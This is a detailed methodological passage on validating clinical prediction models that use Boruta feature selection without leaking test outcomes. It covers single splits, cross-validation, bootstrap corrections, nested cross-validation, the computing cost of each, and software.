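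The closest example is *Development and internal validation of a nomogram*, a study of blood clots in the superficial veins of patients with varicose veins. The researchers started with 24 candidate variables and kept those that the lasso, Boruta and a genetic algorithm all selected. To validate the model, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and correctly repeated the entire selection in each one. But their estimate of optimism combines the effect of selection with ordinary overfitting of the coefficients. To isolate the effect of selection, they would also have had to run the bootstrap with the selected variables held fixed and compare the two results.

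The calculation from the earlier section gives a rough estimate of the inflation in a study the size of the leptospirosis study, with 295 patients, 32 deaths, 57 features and 60 patients in the test set. Suppose one feature is a real predictor with an AUC of 0.76 by itself and the other 56 are noise. Suppose also that Boruta confirms the real feature and the two noise features with the largest chance differences, which is plausible given how many noise features it confirmed in the earlier experiments. The expected test AUC is then about 0.78 if Boruta ran on all the patients and 0.71 if it ran on the training patients alone.

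An inflation of 0.07 could make a mediocre model look fairly good, but a single test set with about seven deaths is far too small to detect it. With ten times as many patients and deaths and the same three features, the inflation falls to about 0.01. These figures assume independent features and a simple linear model, so they are no substitute for measuring the inflation in patient data. Anyone with a health-record dataset and a working Boruta pipeline could do this by running the analysis twice on the same splits, selecting features before setting aside the test set in one run and after in the other.

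## Choosing a validation design that keeps selection out of the test data

Any design that keeps the test patients' outcomes away from Boruta removes the inflation. The designs differ in how precisely they estimate the AUC, how much computing they need and how easily a researcher can break them by accident. It is worth first checking whether the model needs data-driven selection, because a list of predictors fixed in advance cannot leak the test patients' outcomes.

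### Whether to select features at all

In many clinical datasets, selection adds little accuracy. Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, modelled death within 30 days of a heart attack in 2,188 patients from the GUSTO-I trial, about 6% of whom died. One model used eight predictors chosen beforehand, such as age, low blood pressure and shock, while the others started from 17 candidates. They corrected each AUC for overfitting by repeating every selection step in 2,000 resamples of the patients.

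| Model | Predictors kept | AUC on the patients used to build it | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight predictors chosen beforehand | 8 | 0.819 | 0.810 |
| All candidates, no selection | 17 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Lasso | 12 | 0.831 | 0.812 |
| Backward elimination by AIC (a score that balances fit against complexity) | 9 | 0.829 | 0.810 |
| Backward elimination by p-value | 7 | 0.824 | 0.806 |

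The three models with selection looked better than the eight-predictor model, but the correction removed their advantage. These data favoured a fixed list because all 17 candidates were plausible risk factors and there was little noise to remove. Earlier researchers had already used these eight predictors on data from this trial, so the list was not entirely independent of these patients. A fixed list avoids leakage only if it comes from clinical knowledge or from research on other people.

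Nobody can write such a list for thousands of genes or image features, but some methods can use them all. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (Boulesteix and Strobl, 2009) groups classifiers by how much they need preliminary selection. Nearest-neighbour methods, which classify a patient by the most similar patients, need it most because they give noise features as much weight as useful ones. Selection usually doesn't improve the accuracy of the lasso, ridge regression (which shrinks coefficients without removing any), random forests or linear support vector machines. In the tumour data of Ambroise and McLachlan, the error of a support vector machine stayed about the same as they removed genes, until about 64 were left, and then rose.

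One exception is the artificial Madelon data, where Boruta cut the error of a random forest from about 29% to 10%. Boruta is also useful when the researcher wants to know which features relate to the outcome, or when every extra measurement costs money.

Penalised regression can leak too, if a researcher runs the lasso on all the patients and then cross-validates a second model on the features it kept. But common software selects the features, tunes the penalty and fits the model in one function call, so cross-validating that call repeats the selection automatically. *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model*, a simulation study with far more predictors than patients, used penalised regression for model development, as the statistical literature recommends.

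### One split before anyone looks at the outcomes

In the simplest design, the researcher sets the test patients aside first, makes every modelling choice using the remaining patients, and uses the test set once. Yang, Fan and Liu (2026), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model to predict comorbid hypertension*, describe following this order with 600 patients with diabetes. They put 420 in the training set, ran Boruta and the lasso on those alone, and kept the seven features that both selected. They kept the other 180 patients for the final evaluation. Their cross-validation within the 420 used the same seven features throughout, so its AUC is not free of selection bias.

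The split should be stratified, meaning both parts contain the same share of patients with the outcome. If the leptospirosis researchers had drawn 60 of their 295 patients purely at random, the test set would usually have contained three to ten of the 32 deaths. Stratification would have fixed the number at six or seven.

A single split is easy to carry out and easy for a reader to check. *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials* points out that it also leaves room for human judgement. A clinician might look at the features Boruta selected and drop a blood test that few hospitals offer. Nobody could repeat that judgement consistently in fifty rounds of cross-validation.

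The main weakness is imprecision. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals around a test AUC of 0.76, calculated with the Hanley–McNeil formula.

| Test patients | With the outcome | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 0.54 to 0.98 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| 600 | 70 | 0.69 to 0.83 |
| 600 | 300 | 0.72 to 0.80 |

With 60 test patients, the interval is wider than almost any inflation this design is meant to prevent. Ten times as many patients would make it about a third as wide. Its width also depends on how many patients have the outcome. With 600 patients and 70 deaths, the interval is still more than half as wide as with 60 patients and 30 deaths. *Tutorial*, a 2024 guide to prediction research on venous blood clots, advises against validating a model on fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. At the death rate in the leptospirosis study, reaching 100 deaths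 would take a test set of about 920 people.

The result also depends on which patients are in the test set. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* calls a single split "very risky" for this reason when there are many features. *Developing clinical prediction models* warns that some researchers will keep re-splitting the data until they are satisfied with the result. Reporting the best of several splits brings back the bias the design was meant to remove. Recording the random seed in a protocol before the analysis makes this harder to do unnoticed.

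If the outcome is rare, splitting even a very large database may make the model less accurate and its validation less precise. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) raise this concern about suicide prediction in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*.

### Cross-validation with selection in every fold

Cross-validation uses every patient for testing, which makes the estimate more precise. In the leptospirosis data, an AUC of 0.76 based on all 295 patients would have an interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.86, less than half as wide as the one for a test set with seven deaths. This interval is only a guide, since the formula assumes a single fixed model and cross-validation tests several. The standard deviation across folds is not a substitute for it because, as Baygin and colleagues explain, the folds share most of their training patients, so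 their results are not independent.

Each round of cross-validation must rerun Boruta on the training folds alone. The remaining choices are the number of folds and the number of repetitions. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014, *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*) compared ways to correct the AUC for optimism, using British data on Down syndrome screening and pregnancy. Single splits, cross-validation done only once and leave-one-out cross-validation gave estimates that were biased, further from the truth, or both. The bootstrap and cross-validation repeated with new random folds were unbiased.

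Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests one patient at a time, has little advantage over ten-fold cross-validation here. Baygin and colleagues compared the two in 100 simulated studies of 80 people each. For a linear classifier, mean accuracy was 75.5% with leave-one-out and 75.3% with ten folds, and it varied about equally between studies. For a single decision tree, which changes a lot when the data change slightly, accuracy varied more with leave-one-out (a standard deviation of 8.8 points) than with ten folds (7.5 points).

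The difference in computing time matters with Boruta, which has to be rerun on each training set. In the leptospirosis study, ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation need 50 runs, whereas leave-one-out would need 295. Smith and colleagues also found that leave-pair-out cross-validation was unbiased, but it would need 32 × 263 = 8,416 runs here because it holds out every possible pair of one patient with the outcome and one without it.

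Five folds are a sensible default in a study of this size because each test fold would contain six or seven deaths. With ten folds, each would contain about three.

This design is sufficient as long as the researcher fixes everything else in advance, including Boruta's settings, the type of model and the model's own settings, and doesn't use the cross-validated scores to choose any of it. Boulesteix and Strobl tested 124 variants of ten classification methods on gene data with shuffled labels, so that no variant could predict anything. Although they selected genes correctly within the cross-validation, the lowest error among the 124 variants had a median over 20 shuffles of 31% in colon cancer data and 41% in prostate cancer data. Always guessing "tumour" in the colon data is wrong 35% of the time, so the best variant appeared to have found a signal. Researchers who want to tune or compare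 models need nested cross-validation, which the next section explains.

### Bootstrap correction with selection in every resample

The bootstrap estimates how much a model's performance on its own training patients exceeds its performance on others, and then subtracts the difference. Collins and colleagues call the usual version the enhanced bootstrap, while Iba and colleagues call it Harrell's correction:

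1. Run the whole procedure on all the patients, including Boruta, and calculate the model's AUC on those same patients. This is the apparent AUC.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample, which has as many patients as the original data but draws them with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run the whole procedure on this sample, again including Boruta.
4. Calculate the new model's AUC in the bootstrap sample and in the original patients. The first minus the second is the optimism.
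5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, average the optimism and subtract it from the apparent AUC.

If the researcher runs Boruta only in step 1 and uses the same list in every resample, the correction accounts for overfitting of the coefficients but not for the effect of selection. *Development and internal validation of a nomogram*, a study of blood clots in varicose veins, repeated the selection in every resample and recorded how often each of the 24 candidates was selected. These counts show how much the final list depends on the sample.

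Harrell's correction is less reliable for random forests, which Boruta users often train on the selected features. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients, so step 4 partly tests the model on patients it was trained on. A forest of deep trees can nearly memorise those patients, unlike a regression with few predictors.

Bootstrap optimism correction can give a worthless random forest a corrected AUC of about 0.93. Suppose that all features are noise, and that the forest ranks its own training patients perfectly but places patients it has not seen somewhere in the middle. The apparent AUC is 1. When a bootstrap model is tested on the original patients, it can misrank a pair (one patient with the outcome and one without) only if both were left out of its sample. This is true of 0.368², or 13.5%, of pairs, and the model ranks half of those correctly. Its AUC is therefore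 about 0.93, so the correction subtracts only 0.07 from the apparent AUC. Repeating Boruta in every resample does not help, because the error comes from the overlap between training and test patients.

The .632 and .632+ estimators deal with the overlap by also testing each bootstrap model on the patients its sample left out. Write A for the apparent AUC and B for the average AUC in the left-out patients. The .632 estimate is 0.368 × A + 0.632 × B. It tends to be too high when A is far too high, so the .632+ estimator gives B more weight the more the model overfits:

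R = (A − B) / (A − 0.5)

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × R)

.632+ estimate = (1 − w) × A + w × B

R measures overfitting on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 0.5 is the AUC of a model with no information. If R falls outside that range, the researcher sets it to the nearest limit. In the noise example, A is 1 and B is 0.5, which gives a .632 estimate of 0.68. R and w are both 1, so the .632+ estimate is 0.50, which is correct.

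When the predictors carry some real signal, the .632+ estimate can still be too high for a random forest. If the apparent AUC (A) is 1 and the AUC in patients left out of the bootstrap samples (B) is 0.70, the weight on B (w) is 0.81 and the estimate is 0.76. Part of the extra 0.06 is justified, because each bootstrap model is trained on fewer distinct patients than the final model will be. But the increase comes from the apparent AUC of 1, which a forest could reach with or without signal.

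Published comparisons cover regression better than forests. Iba and colleagues simulated several kinds of logistic regression and found that all three estimators worked well with at least ten patients with the outcome per candidate predictor. Below that, all three were biased, in directions that depended on the setting. The .632+ estimator generally had the least bias, but its typical error was no smaller than the others' and was sometimes larger for penalised models. The leptospirosis study, with 32 deaths and 57 candidates, has about 0.6 deaths per candidate. Ambroise and McLachlan measured error rates instead of AUC. They found the .632+ estimator more biased than ten-fold cross-validation in the colon data, but slightly closer to the truth on average in both of their datasets.

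Repeated patients probably also affect Boruta. A random forest measures importance on the patients left out of each tree, but in a bootstrap sample a left-out patient may have an exact copy among those used to build the tree. A noise feature can help match the two copies because it has the same value in both, whereas shuffling gives them different values of its shadow feature. Boruta should therefore confirm more noise features in a bootstrap sample than in the original data. Repeated patients also leak information between folds if the researcher tunes a model by cross-validation within the bootstrap sample, because the same patient can be in both the training and test folds.

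The bootstrap is therefore a good choice for a regression on a modest number of candidates, and repeated cross-validation is safer for Boruta followed by a forest. Repeated cross-validation also needs less computation. The review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* found that studies using the bootstrap typically drew 1,000 samples, which would mean running Boruta 1,000 times instead of 50.

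### A separate cohort

Patients from another hospital or a later period provide an independent test if their data were not used to select features. Yang and colleagues set aside 300 patients from a second centre until the end. Even if no model is trained on such a cohort, it stops being independent when researchers pool it with the development cohort to run Boruta, keep only features associated with the outcome in both cohorts, or drop a feature because the model did badly in the second one. Removing features that the second hospital does not measure is harmless, because that decision does not use the outcomes.

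Unlike the other designs, testing on a separate cohort also shows whether the model works in another setting, which makes a drop in AUC harder to interpret. If a model has an AUC of 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.75 at another hospital, the drop may be due to leakage, different patients or different equipment. Researchers therefore also need an internal estimate that is free of leakage.

Collins and colleagues consider it inefficient to hold back an external cohort when first developing a model, and they reject doing so merely to satisfy editors or reviewers. If the data come from several centres, they prefer internal-external cross-validation. The researcher leaves out one centre at a time, runs Boruta and fits the model on the others, and tests it on the one left out. The final model uses data from all the centres. With only three or four centres, Baygin and colleagues advise showing each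 centre's result, because an average of so few results is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

Random splits of one dataset cannot reveal a flaw that affects all of it, such as the overlap between scanning month and diagnosis in the study of urine samples.

### Patients with several records

If some patients have several admissions, scans or blood samples, or data from both eyes, all of a patient's records must stay on the same side of every split, including the inner folds used for tuning. Otherwise the model can do well by recognising patients from its training data.

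An exception is a model meant for later records of the same people, such as one that learns an individual's normal EEG. It can be trained on earlier records and tested on later ones.

Repeated records also make a dataset look larger than it is. With an average of m records per patient and a correlation of ρ between records of the same patient, N records carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent ones. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 EEG segments from 30 people. With a correlation of 0.6, those segments are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Boruta treats all 600 rows as independent when it shuffles the shadow features, so a chance difference between a few people can look like consistent evidence that a feature matters. If the prediction task allows, running Boruta on one summary row per patient avoids this.

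### Whether holding patients out of selection wastes data

After cross-validation, the published model comes from a final run on all 295 patients, so selecting features on everyone beforehand gains nothing and makes the AUC less trustworthy. Researchers with few patients sometimes object that Boruta needs all of them to find weak predictors. This is a fair argument about the final model, but it does not justify using test patients to select features during validation.

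Only a permanent hold-out reduces the data used to train the published model, because that model is never trained on the test patients. With a temporary hold-out, researchers train the model again on all patients after testing. Sauer and colleagues recommend a permanent hold-out only if the dataset is large enough or if training again would take too much computing.

Holding patients out leaves fewer for feature selection. If Boruta misses a weak predictor with 236 patients but would find it with 295, the cross-validated AUC will be slightly too low for the final model. More folds reduce this error, which at least doesn't inflate the model's performance.

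### Choosing by sample size, candidates and tuning

The numbers below are of patients, not records, and follow the ranges that Baygin and colleagues suggest as working guides. If the outcome is rare, the number of patients who have it is a better guide than the total, so a study of 5,000 people with 40 deaths counts as small. "Tuning" means any choice based on performance scores, including the choice between Boruta and another selection method.

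| Patients | Candidate features | Tuning | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Short list fixed in advance | None | Bootstrap correction for a regression; repeated cross-validation for a forest |
| Under 100 | A few dozen | None | Prefer a fixed list or penalised regression; if selecting, repeated five-fold cross-validation with selection in every fold |
| Under 100 | Hundreds or thousands | Any | Penalised regression with few settings to tune, in repeated nested cross-validation; treat the result as exploratory |
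| 100 to 1,000 | Any number | None | Repeated five- or ten-fold cross-validation with selection in every fold |
| 100 to 1,000 | Any number | Some | Nested cross-validation with a short list of options |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | A few dozen | None | One round of five- or ten-fold cross-validation with selection in every fold |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Any number | Some | Nested cross-validation, or one split if the test set has at least 100 patients with the outcome |
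| Over 10,000 | Any number | Any | One split made in advance, with at least 100 patients with the outcome in the test set |
| Several centres | Any number | Any | Leave out one centre at a time, with selection and any tuning repeated on the others |

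## Nested cross-validation with Boruta, step by step

Researchers who tune a model need a second cross-validation, because the scores that guided the tuning overstate the model's performance. Nested cross-validation places one cross-validation inside another. The inner one chooses the settings, and the outer one measures how well the resulting models predict outcomes in patients whose data were not used to choose those settings.

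### The algorithm

The example study is the same size as the leptospirosis study, with 295 patients and 32 deaths. The researcher wants to train a random forest on the features Boruta confirms and choose among 20 settings for the forest, such as different tree depths. The candidate features, the 20 settings and Boruta's own settings stay fixed throughout.

1. Divide the patients at random into five outer folds with about the same share of deaths in each.
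2. Set one outer fold aside. The other four form the outer training set.
3. Divide the outer training set into five inner folds, again with about the same share of deaths in each.
4. Set one inner fold aside. On the other four, estimate the preprocessing (such as the medians that replace missing values), run Boruta, and train a forest on the confirmed features with each of the 20 settings. Calculate each forest's AUC on the inner fold that was set aside.
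5. Repeat step 4 for the other inner folds. Average the five AUCs for each setting and choose the setting with the highest average.
6. On the whole outer training set, estimate the preprocessing again, rerun Boruta and train one forest with the chosen setting.
7. Apply that preprocessing, feature list and forest unchanged to the outer fold from step 2. Save the predictions, the AUC and the feature list.
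8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for the other outer folds.
9. Average the five outer AUCs. This is the estimate of performance.
10. To build the final model, run steps 3 to 6 once more with all 295 patients as the training set.

Each outer training set has 236 patients, and each training set in step 4 has about 189, of whom about 20 died. Step 6 reruns Boruta because the feature lists from step 4 came from these smaller training sets and served only to compare the settings.

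The chosen settings may differ between outer folds, as the feature lists do. This is acceptable because each outer fold tests a fresh run of the same procedure.

### What the inner loop is for

Cross-validation can help choose a model or assess one. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone first clearly distinguished the two uses in the 1970s. Using a single cross-validation for both biases the assessment, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck.

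Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 noise features, so the true error of any classifier was 50%. They tuned two classifiers, shrunken centroids and a support vector machine, by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validated error. Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile after pulling both profiles towards the overall average.

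| Classifier | Cross-validated error at the chosen settings | Error on new samples | Datasets with an estimated error below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids, one setting tuned | 37.8% | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| Support vector machine, two settings tuned | 41.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |

For the support vector machine, Varma and Simon reselected the three features with the largest t statistics in every round. The gap of eight percentage points therefore came from taking the lowest of many error estimates, not from feature selection. If K settings are equally good and their error estimates vary independently, the lowest estimate is below the true error with a probability of 1 − (1/2)ᴷ, which is 97% for five settings.

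Nested cross-validation removed the optimism. On noise, shrunken centroids had a nested error of 54.2%. On data with ten real features, the support vector machine had a nested error of 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%.

Varma and Simon attribute both overestimates to the outer loop, which left out one sample at a time and so trained on 39 samples instead of 40. The smaller training set cannot explain the 54.2% estimate, because more training data does not help when every feature is noise. A more likely reason is that leaving out one sample leaves 19 from its class and 20 from the other, which biases the classifier slightly towards the wrong class. Stratified outer folds of several patients largely avoid this imbalance.

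Leave-one-out is also a poor choice for the inner loop. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a 2014 simulation study from chemistry, found that it tends to select overly complex models. Holding out too many cases could make the chosen model too simple. Five or ten inner folds are a reasonable compromise. The same study calls the error estimates from the inner loop "untrustworthy", so a paper should not report them as performance.

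### Boruta in every inner fold or once per outer training set

The algorithm above reruns Boruta in every inner fold. A faster version runs it once on each outer training set, before step 3, and uses the resulting feature list for all five inner folds and for the forest in step 6.

The outer AUC is valid in both versions, because Boruta never uses the outcomes of the outer fold. But the faster version repeats the third of the six workflows described earlier inside each outer training set, so the inner AUCs are too high and may lead the researcher to choose the wrong settings. The outer AUC is then a valid estimate for a slightly worse model than the researcher could have built.

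How much this matters depends on what the inner loop is used to choose. If it only chooses between a few similar settings for a forest, a wrong choice does little harm, and running Boruta once per outer training set is a sensible way to save computation. If it compares different algorithms, penalty strengths or numbers of features, Boruta should run in every inner fold. The same applies if the researcher tunes Boruta's own settings, because the inner scores would otherwise favour whichever setting let through the most chance patterns. The final model in step 10 must use whichever version the researcher tested.

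### What it costs

With K₁ outer folds, K₂ inner folds and S settings, nested cross-validation trains K₁ × (K₂ × S + 1) models, as Baygin and colleagues show. In the example, that is 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 forests.

| | Boruta in every inner fold | Boruta once per outer training set |
|---|---|---|
| Forests trained to compare settings | 500 | 500 |
| Forests tested on the outer folds | 5 | 5 |
| Boruta runs | 30 | 5 |
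| Boruta runs with ten repetitions | 300 | 50 |
| Extra Boruta runs for the final model | 6 | 1 |

Of the 30 runs, 25 are in the inner folds and five are on the outer training sets. Boruta usually takes most of the computing time, because a single run can train about 100 forests on twice the number of features under the R package's default limit. If one run takes five minutes, the Boruta runs for ten repetitions take 25 hours in the full version and about four hours in the faster one.

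If a program treats Boruta and the forest as one unit and tries 20 forest settings, it may rerun Boruta for each setting, although the feature list doesn't depend on those settings. Boruta then runs 505 times instead of 30. Storing the feature list for each inner training set and reusing it across settings avoids the extra runs without causing leakage.

The number of combinations of settings can also grow faster than researchers expect. Baygin and colleagues give the example of five settings with four values each, which make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, not 20. With ten outer and five inner folds, this requires 51,210 model fits. Trying 100 random combinations instead reduces the number to 5,010, and using three inner folds instead of five reduces it by about another 40%. These reductions are safe as long as no result from an outer fold influences which settings the researcher tries.

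### Selecting first and nesting only the tuning

A common mistake is to run Boruta on all 295 patients and then apply nested cross-validation to the forest alone. Boruta has then already used data from every outer fold to choose the features, even though the code contains two loops and the researchers can truthfully report nested cross-validation.

| Step | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outer split | Nothing that uses the outcome | Boruta on all 295 patients |
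| In each outer training set | Boruta, tuning, refit | Tuning and refit with the fixed list |
| On the outer fold | Sound AUC | AUC too high |

The inner loop cannot correct this, because it only removes the bias from tuning. In example A of the earlier calculation (200 patients and 1,000 noise features, ten of which were kept), the expected AUC in the outer folds would be about 0.79, the same as with a single split.

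The mistake can also occur in a step that looks like data preparation. A researcher might discard features with p-values above 0.2 before starting, or use cross-validation to find a stable feature list. Casiraghi and colleagues, for example, combined Boruta with another selector in a ten-fold scheme to make their selection more robust. Such a scheme is part of the modelling procedure, so nested cross-validation would have to repeat all of it inside each outer training set.

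### What the estimate describes

As in any cross-validation, the outer AUC measures the performance of the modelling procedure, not of one particular model. Simon points out that if the final model is built on all the patients, no independent patients are left to test it.

The 2012 study *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of one particular trained classifier. The outer AUC estimates the average performance of models built in the same way on about as many patients. The final model could be somewhat better or worse.

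In *Age-Associated Plasma Protein Signatures and Proteomic Age Estimation*, Arbatskiy, Balandin and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of 350 people from 222 blood proteins, selecting the proteins separately in each training set. When they kept eight proteins, the average error was 11.83 years. They then selected a final list of eight proteins using data from all 350 people. They write that the 11.83-year error applies to the strategy of keeping eight proteins, and that the specific list still has to be tested in an independent dataset.

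### The final model

Step 10 produces the final model by running the same procedure on all 295 patients. Comparing the settings in this run produces new cross-validated scores. The highest score will usually exceed the outer AUC, but the researcher should still report the outer AUC.

Several alternatives look reasonable but don't match what the outer loop tested:

- **Publishing the best of the five outer models.** Its high AUC is partly luck, and it was trained on only 236 patients.
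- **Keeping only the features that all five outer folds selected.** This is a different selection rule, which usually gives a shorter list, and the outer AUC does not describe its performance.
- **Dropping a feature after looking at the outer results.** The outer folds then take part in the selection.

### How often each feature was chosen

The outer loop also shows how much the feature list depends on which patients are in the sample. With ten repetitions of five outer folds, step 6 produces 50 lists. The following table uses invented numbers to show how a paper might summarise them.

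| Feature | Times confirmed (of 50) | In the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 | Yes |
| Creatinine | 47 | Yes |
| Platelet count | 41 | Yes |
| Systolic blood pressure | 23 | Yes |
| Potassium | 19 | No |
| Haemoglobin | 4 | No |

In this invented study, Boruta selected age and creatinine almost regardless of which patients it used. Blood pressure is in the final model and potassium is not, but Boruta selected them almost equally often. A slightly different sample could easily have reversed this result, so the paper should not describe blood pressure as an established predictor and potassium as irrelevant. It would also help to report the range of list lengths and how often Boruta confirmed no features.

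A high count does not prove that a feature is related to the outcome. Within one repetition, any two outer training sets share three-quarters of their patients, so a chance pattern in the whole sample tends to appear in most of them. *Nested Loop Cross Validation for Classification using nlcv* (Talloen, 2024) gives examples from simulated data with 40 samples and 1,000 genes, ranked by random forest importance. When all the genes were noise, the most frequently selected one was chosen in 70% of 20 runs. When five genes were weakly related to the outcome, one noise gene was selected in 90% of the runs and one of the five in only 60%.

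There is no standard cutoff for calling a feature stable. *A random forest based biomarker discovery and power analysis framework* used two, one requiring that a feature be selected in more than five of 100 iterations and the other in at least 90. A list of "stable features" is hard to interpret unless the paper states the cutoff.

A flaw that affects the whole dataset can also make a feature list stable. In the study by Arbatskiy and colleagues, selection on the full dataset and in two of the five folds produced the same eight proteins, and the other three folds shared seven of them. But the laboratory had not processed the samples in random order, and processing order alone predicted age with an error of 3.98 years, far better than the proteins did. When the researchers held out whole laboratory batches, the error of their best protein model rose from about 8.9 years to between 10.6 and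 11.9. As with the urine samples described earlier, random folds could not have revealed this problem.

### When Boruta confirms nothing

In a small study with weak predictors, Boruta may reject every feature in some training sets. Most software cannot train a model without features, so the program stops or skips the fold. Skipping it biases the performance estimate upwards, because the remaining folds are those in which Boruta selected at least one feature.

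The researcher should decide beforehand what the procedure does if Boruta confirms no features in an outer training set. The simplest rule is to give every patient the same predicted risk, the share of deaths in the training set, which makes the AUC in that fold 0.5. The researcher could also use the tentative features or the single most important feature. Any of these rules is acceptable if the researcher also applies it to the final model. If Boruta confirms nothing in many of the outer training sets, the data may not support a prediction model, whatever the average AUC.

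Empty selections also affect how to combine the outer folds. Some researchers pool all 295 outer predictions and calculate one AUC instead of averaging five. Baygin and colleagues generally prefer pooling because readers can recalculate every result from the saved predictions. For the AUC, however, pooling means comparing patients whose predictions came from different models. Suppose that Boruta confirms nothing in any fold. Three folds have six deaths and two have seven, so patients in a fold with seven deaths get a slightly lower predicted risk, because fewer deaths remain in the training set. The pooled AUC is then 0.48, while the average of the five AUCs is exactly 0.50. The difference is small here but would be larger if the folds were not stratified. Averaging is therefore safer for the AUC, but the pooled predictions are still useful for checking whether predicted risks match observed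 ones.

### Rare outcomes

Nested cross-validation divides the patients twice, so if the outcome is rare, the inner folds may contain very few events. With 32 deaths and five folds in each loop, an inner fold has only about five deaths. With ten folds in each loop, it would have about three, and a single patient could change which setting is chosen. The program described in *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* uses ten folds, or automatically fewer if the smaller class has too few patients.

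Some researchers balance the classes by duplicating patients with the outcome or creating artificial patients similar to them. This must happen after the split and only in the training part, because otherwise copies of a patient can end up in both the training and test parts. In the inner loop, balancing must come after the inner fold has been set aside. Duplicates probably also make Boruta confirm more noise features, for the reason given earlier for bootstrap samples. Giving the rarer class more weight in the forest avoids duplicates.

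Neither method should change the test folds, which need to keep the natural share of patients with the outcome. The AUC doesn't depend on that share, but other measures do, such as the proportion of positive predictions that are correct.

### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

The AUC varies with the random division into folds, and in a small study it can vary a lot. *Estimating misclassification error* describes 10 to 30 repetitions as the generally accepted number. Each repetition must run both loops again with new folds. The average AUC then depends much less on any one division, but it still comes from the same 295 patients.

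The spread of the AUCs across folds does not give a valid confidence interval. Suppose ten repetitions yield 50 outer AUCs with a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Dividing 0.11 by the square root of 50 gives a standard error of about 0.016, which suggests a 95% interval of about ±0.03. The interval given earlier for an AUC of 0.76 in these 295 patients was about ±0.10, roughly three times as wide. *Validating the validation*, a 2020 reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of chemicals, cites extensive simulations in which the standard error across folds considerably understated the actual error.

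Baygin and colleagues cite a proof that no unbiased estimate of the variance is possible from the fold results alone. They describe Nadeau and Bengio's approximate correction for comparing two algorithms on the same folds. It replaces 1/R in the variance of the mean with 1/R + (test patients/training patients), where R is the total number of folds across all repetitions. In their example, 50 paired differences from repeated ten-fold cross-validation have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. An ordinary t-test gives p = 0.00006, but the corrected test gives p = 0.09.

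Applying the same correction to the 50 AUCs above gives an interval of about ±0.11, close to the ±0.10 from the formula based on the number of patients. Both are rough, but much better than ±0.03.

### Whether nesting is often unnecessary

In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) argue that researchers can usually do without the second loop when choosing an algorithm. They compared nested cross-validation with what they call flat cross-validation, which uses the same scores to tune each algorithm and to choose between the tuned algorithms. They divided each of 115 public datasets in half six times, chose an algorithm on one half and measured accuracy on the other.

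Flat and nested cross-validation picked the same algorithm in 71% of cases when choosing among the three strongest, and in 62% when choosing among all 12. Where they disagreed, the choice made little practical difference because, on average, the difference in accuracy was smaller than the error in the nested estimate.

This is good evidence for a narrower claim than the title suggests. Wainer and Cawley studied which algorithm to choose, not what performance to report, and they accept that scores from flat cross-validation are optimistic. Their algorithms had at most three settings to tune, and their experiment had no separate feature selection step. They are less confident in the result when algorithms differ greatly in their number of settings. In their experiment, flat cross-validation ranked gradient boosting first on average, while nested cross-validation ranked it third, possibly because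 it had one more setting than the algorithms closest to it in performance.

In step 10 of the algorithm, the final model always gets its settings from a flat cross-validation on all the patients, and their result does suggest that this is a reasonable way to choose them. But Boruta would still have to run inside each fold of that cross-validation.

How much the flat score overstates performance depends on the data. In the protein study, with 350 people and proteins reselected in every fold, the best flat error was 8.90 years and the nested error was 9.10, a difference well within the variation between folds. In the simulations by Varma and Simon, with 40 samples and no signal, the gap was 8 to 12 percentage points. With several thousand patients and only a few settings to compare, the flat score would probably be only slightly optimistic, as long as Boruta ran in every fold. In a study with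 32 deaths, nested cross-validation is worth the computing time.

### Software

The Python library scikit-learn has a Pipeline object that joins preprocessing, feature selection and the model into one unit. Training the Pipeline repeats every step on the current training patients alone. A grid search over the Pipeline forms the inner loop, and cross-validating the grid search forms the outer loop. Baygin and colleagues publish an example for scikit-learn 1.8.0 that uses a simple filter in place of Boruta and keeps each patient's records together in both loops. A separate package, BorutaPy, provides a version of Boruta that works in a Pipeline. The Pipeline's memory option stores the results of earlier steps, which can prevent the 505 Boruta runs described above.

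The Pipeline prevents leakage only from the steps inside it. If earlier code runs Boruta on the complete dataset and passes the selected columns to the Pipeline, the result is leaky no matter how carefully the researcher wrote the rest.

*nestedcv* (2023), by Lewis, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, presents an R package of the same name designed for data with many features. *Man pages for nestedcv* lists a Boruta filter, a function that checks the class balance in the training folds, and a plot of how stable the selected features are. The filter runs once per outer training set, so this is the version that takes less computation but has biased inner scores. The package's R-universe page lists defaults of ten outer and ten inner folds, which is too many for a study with 32 deaths.

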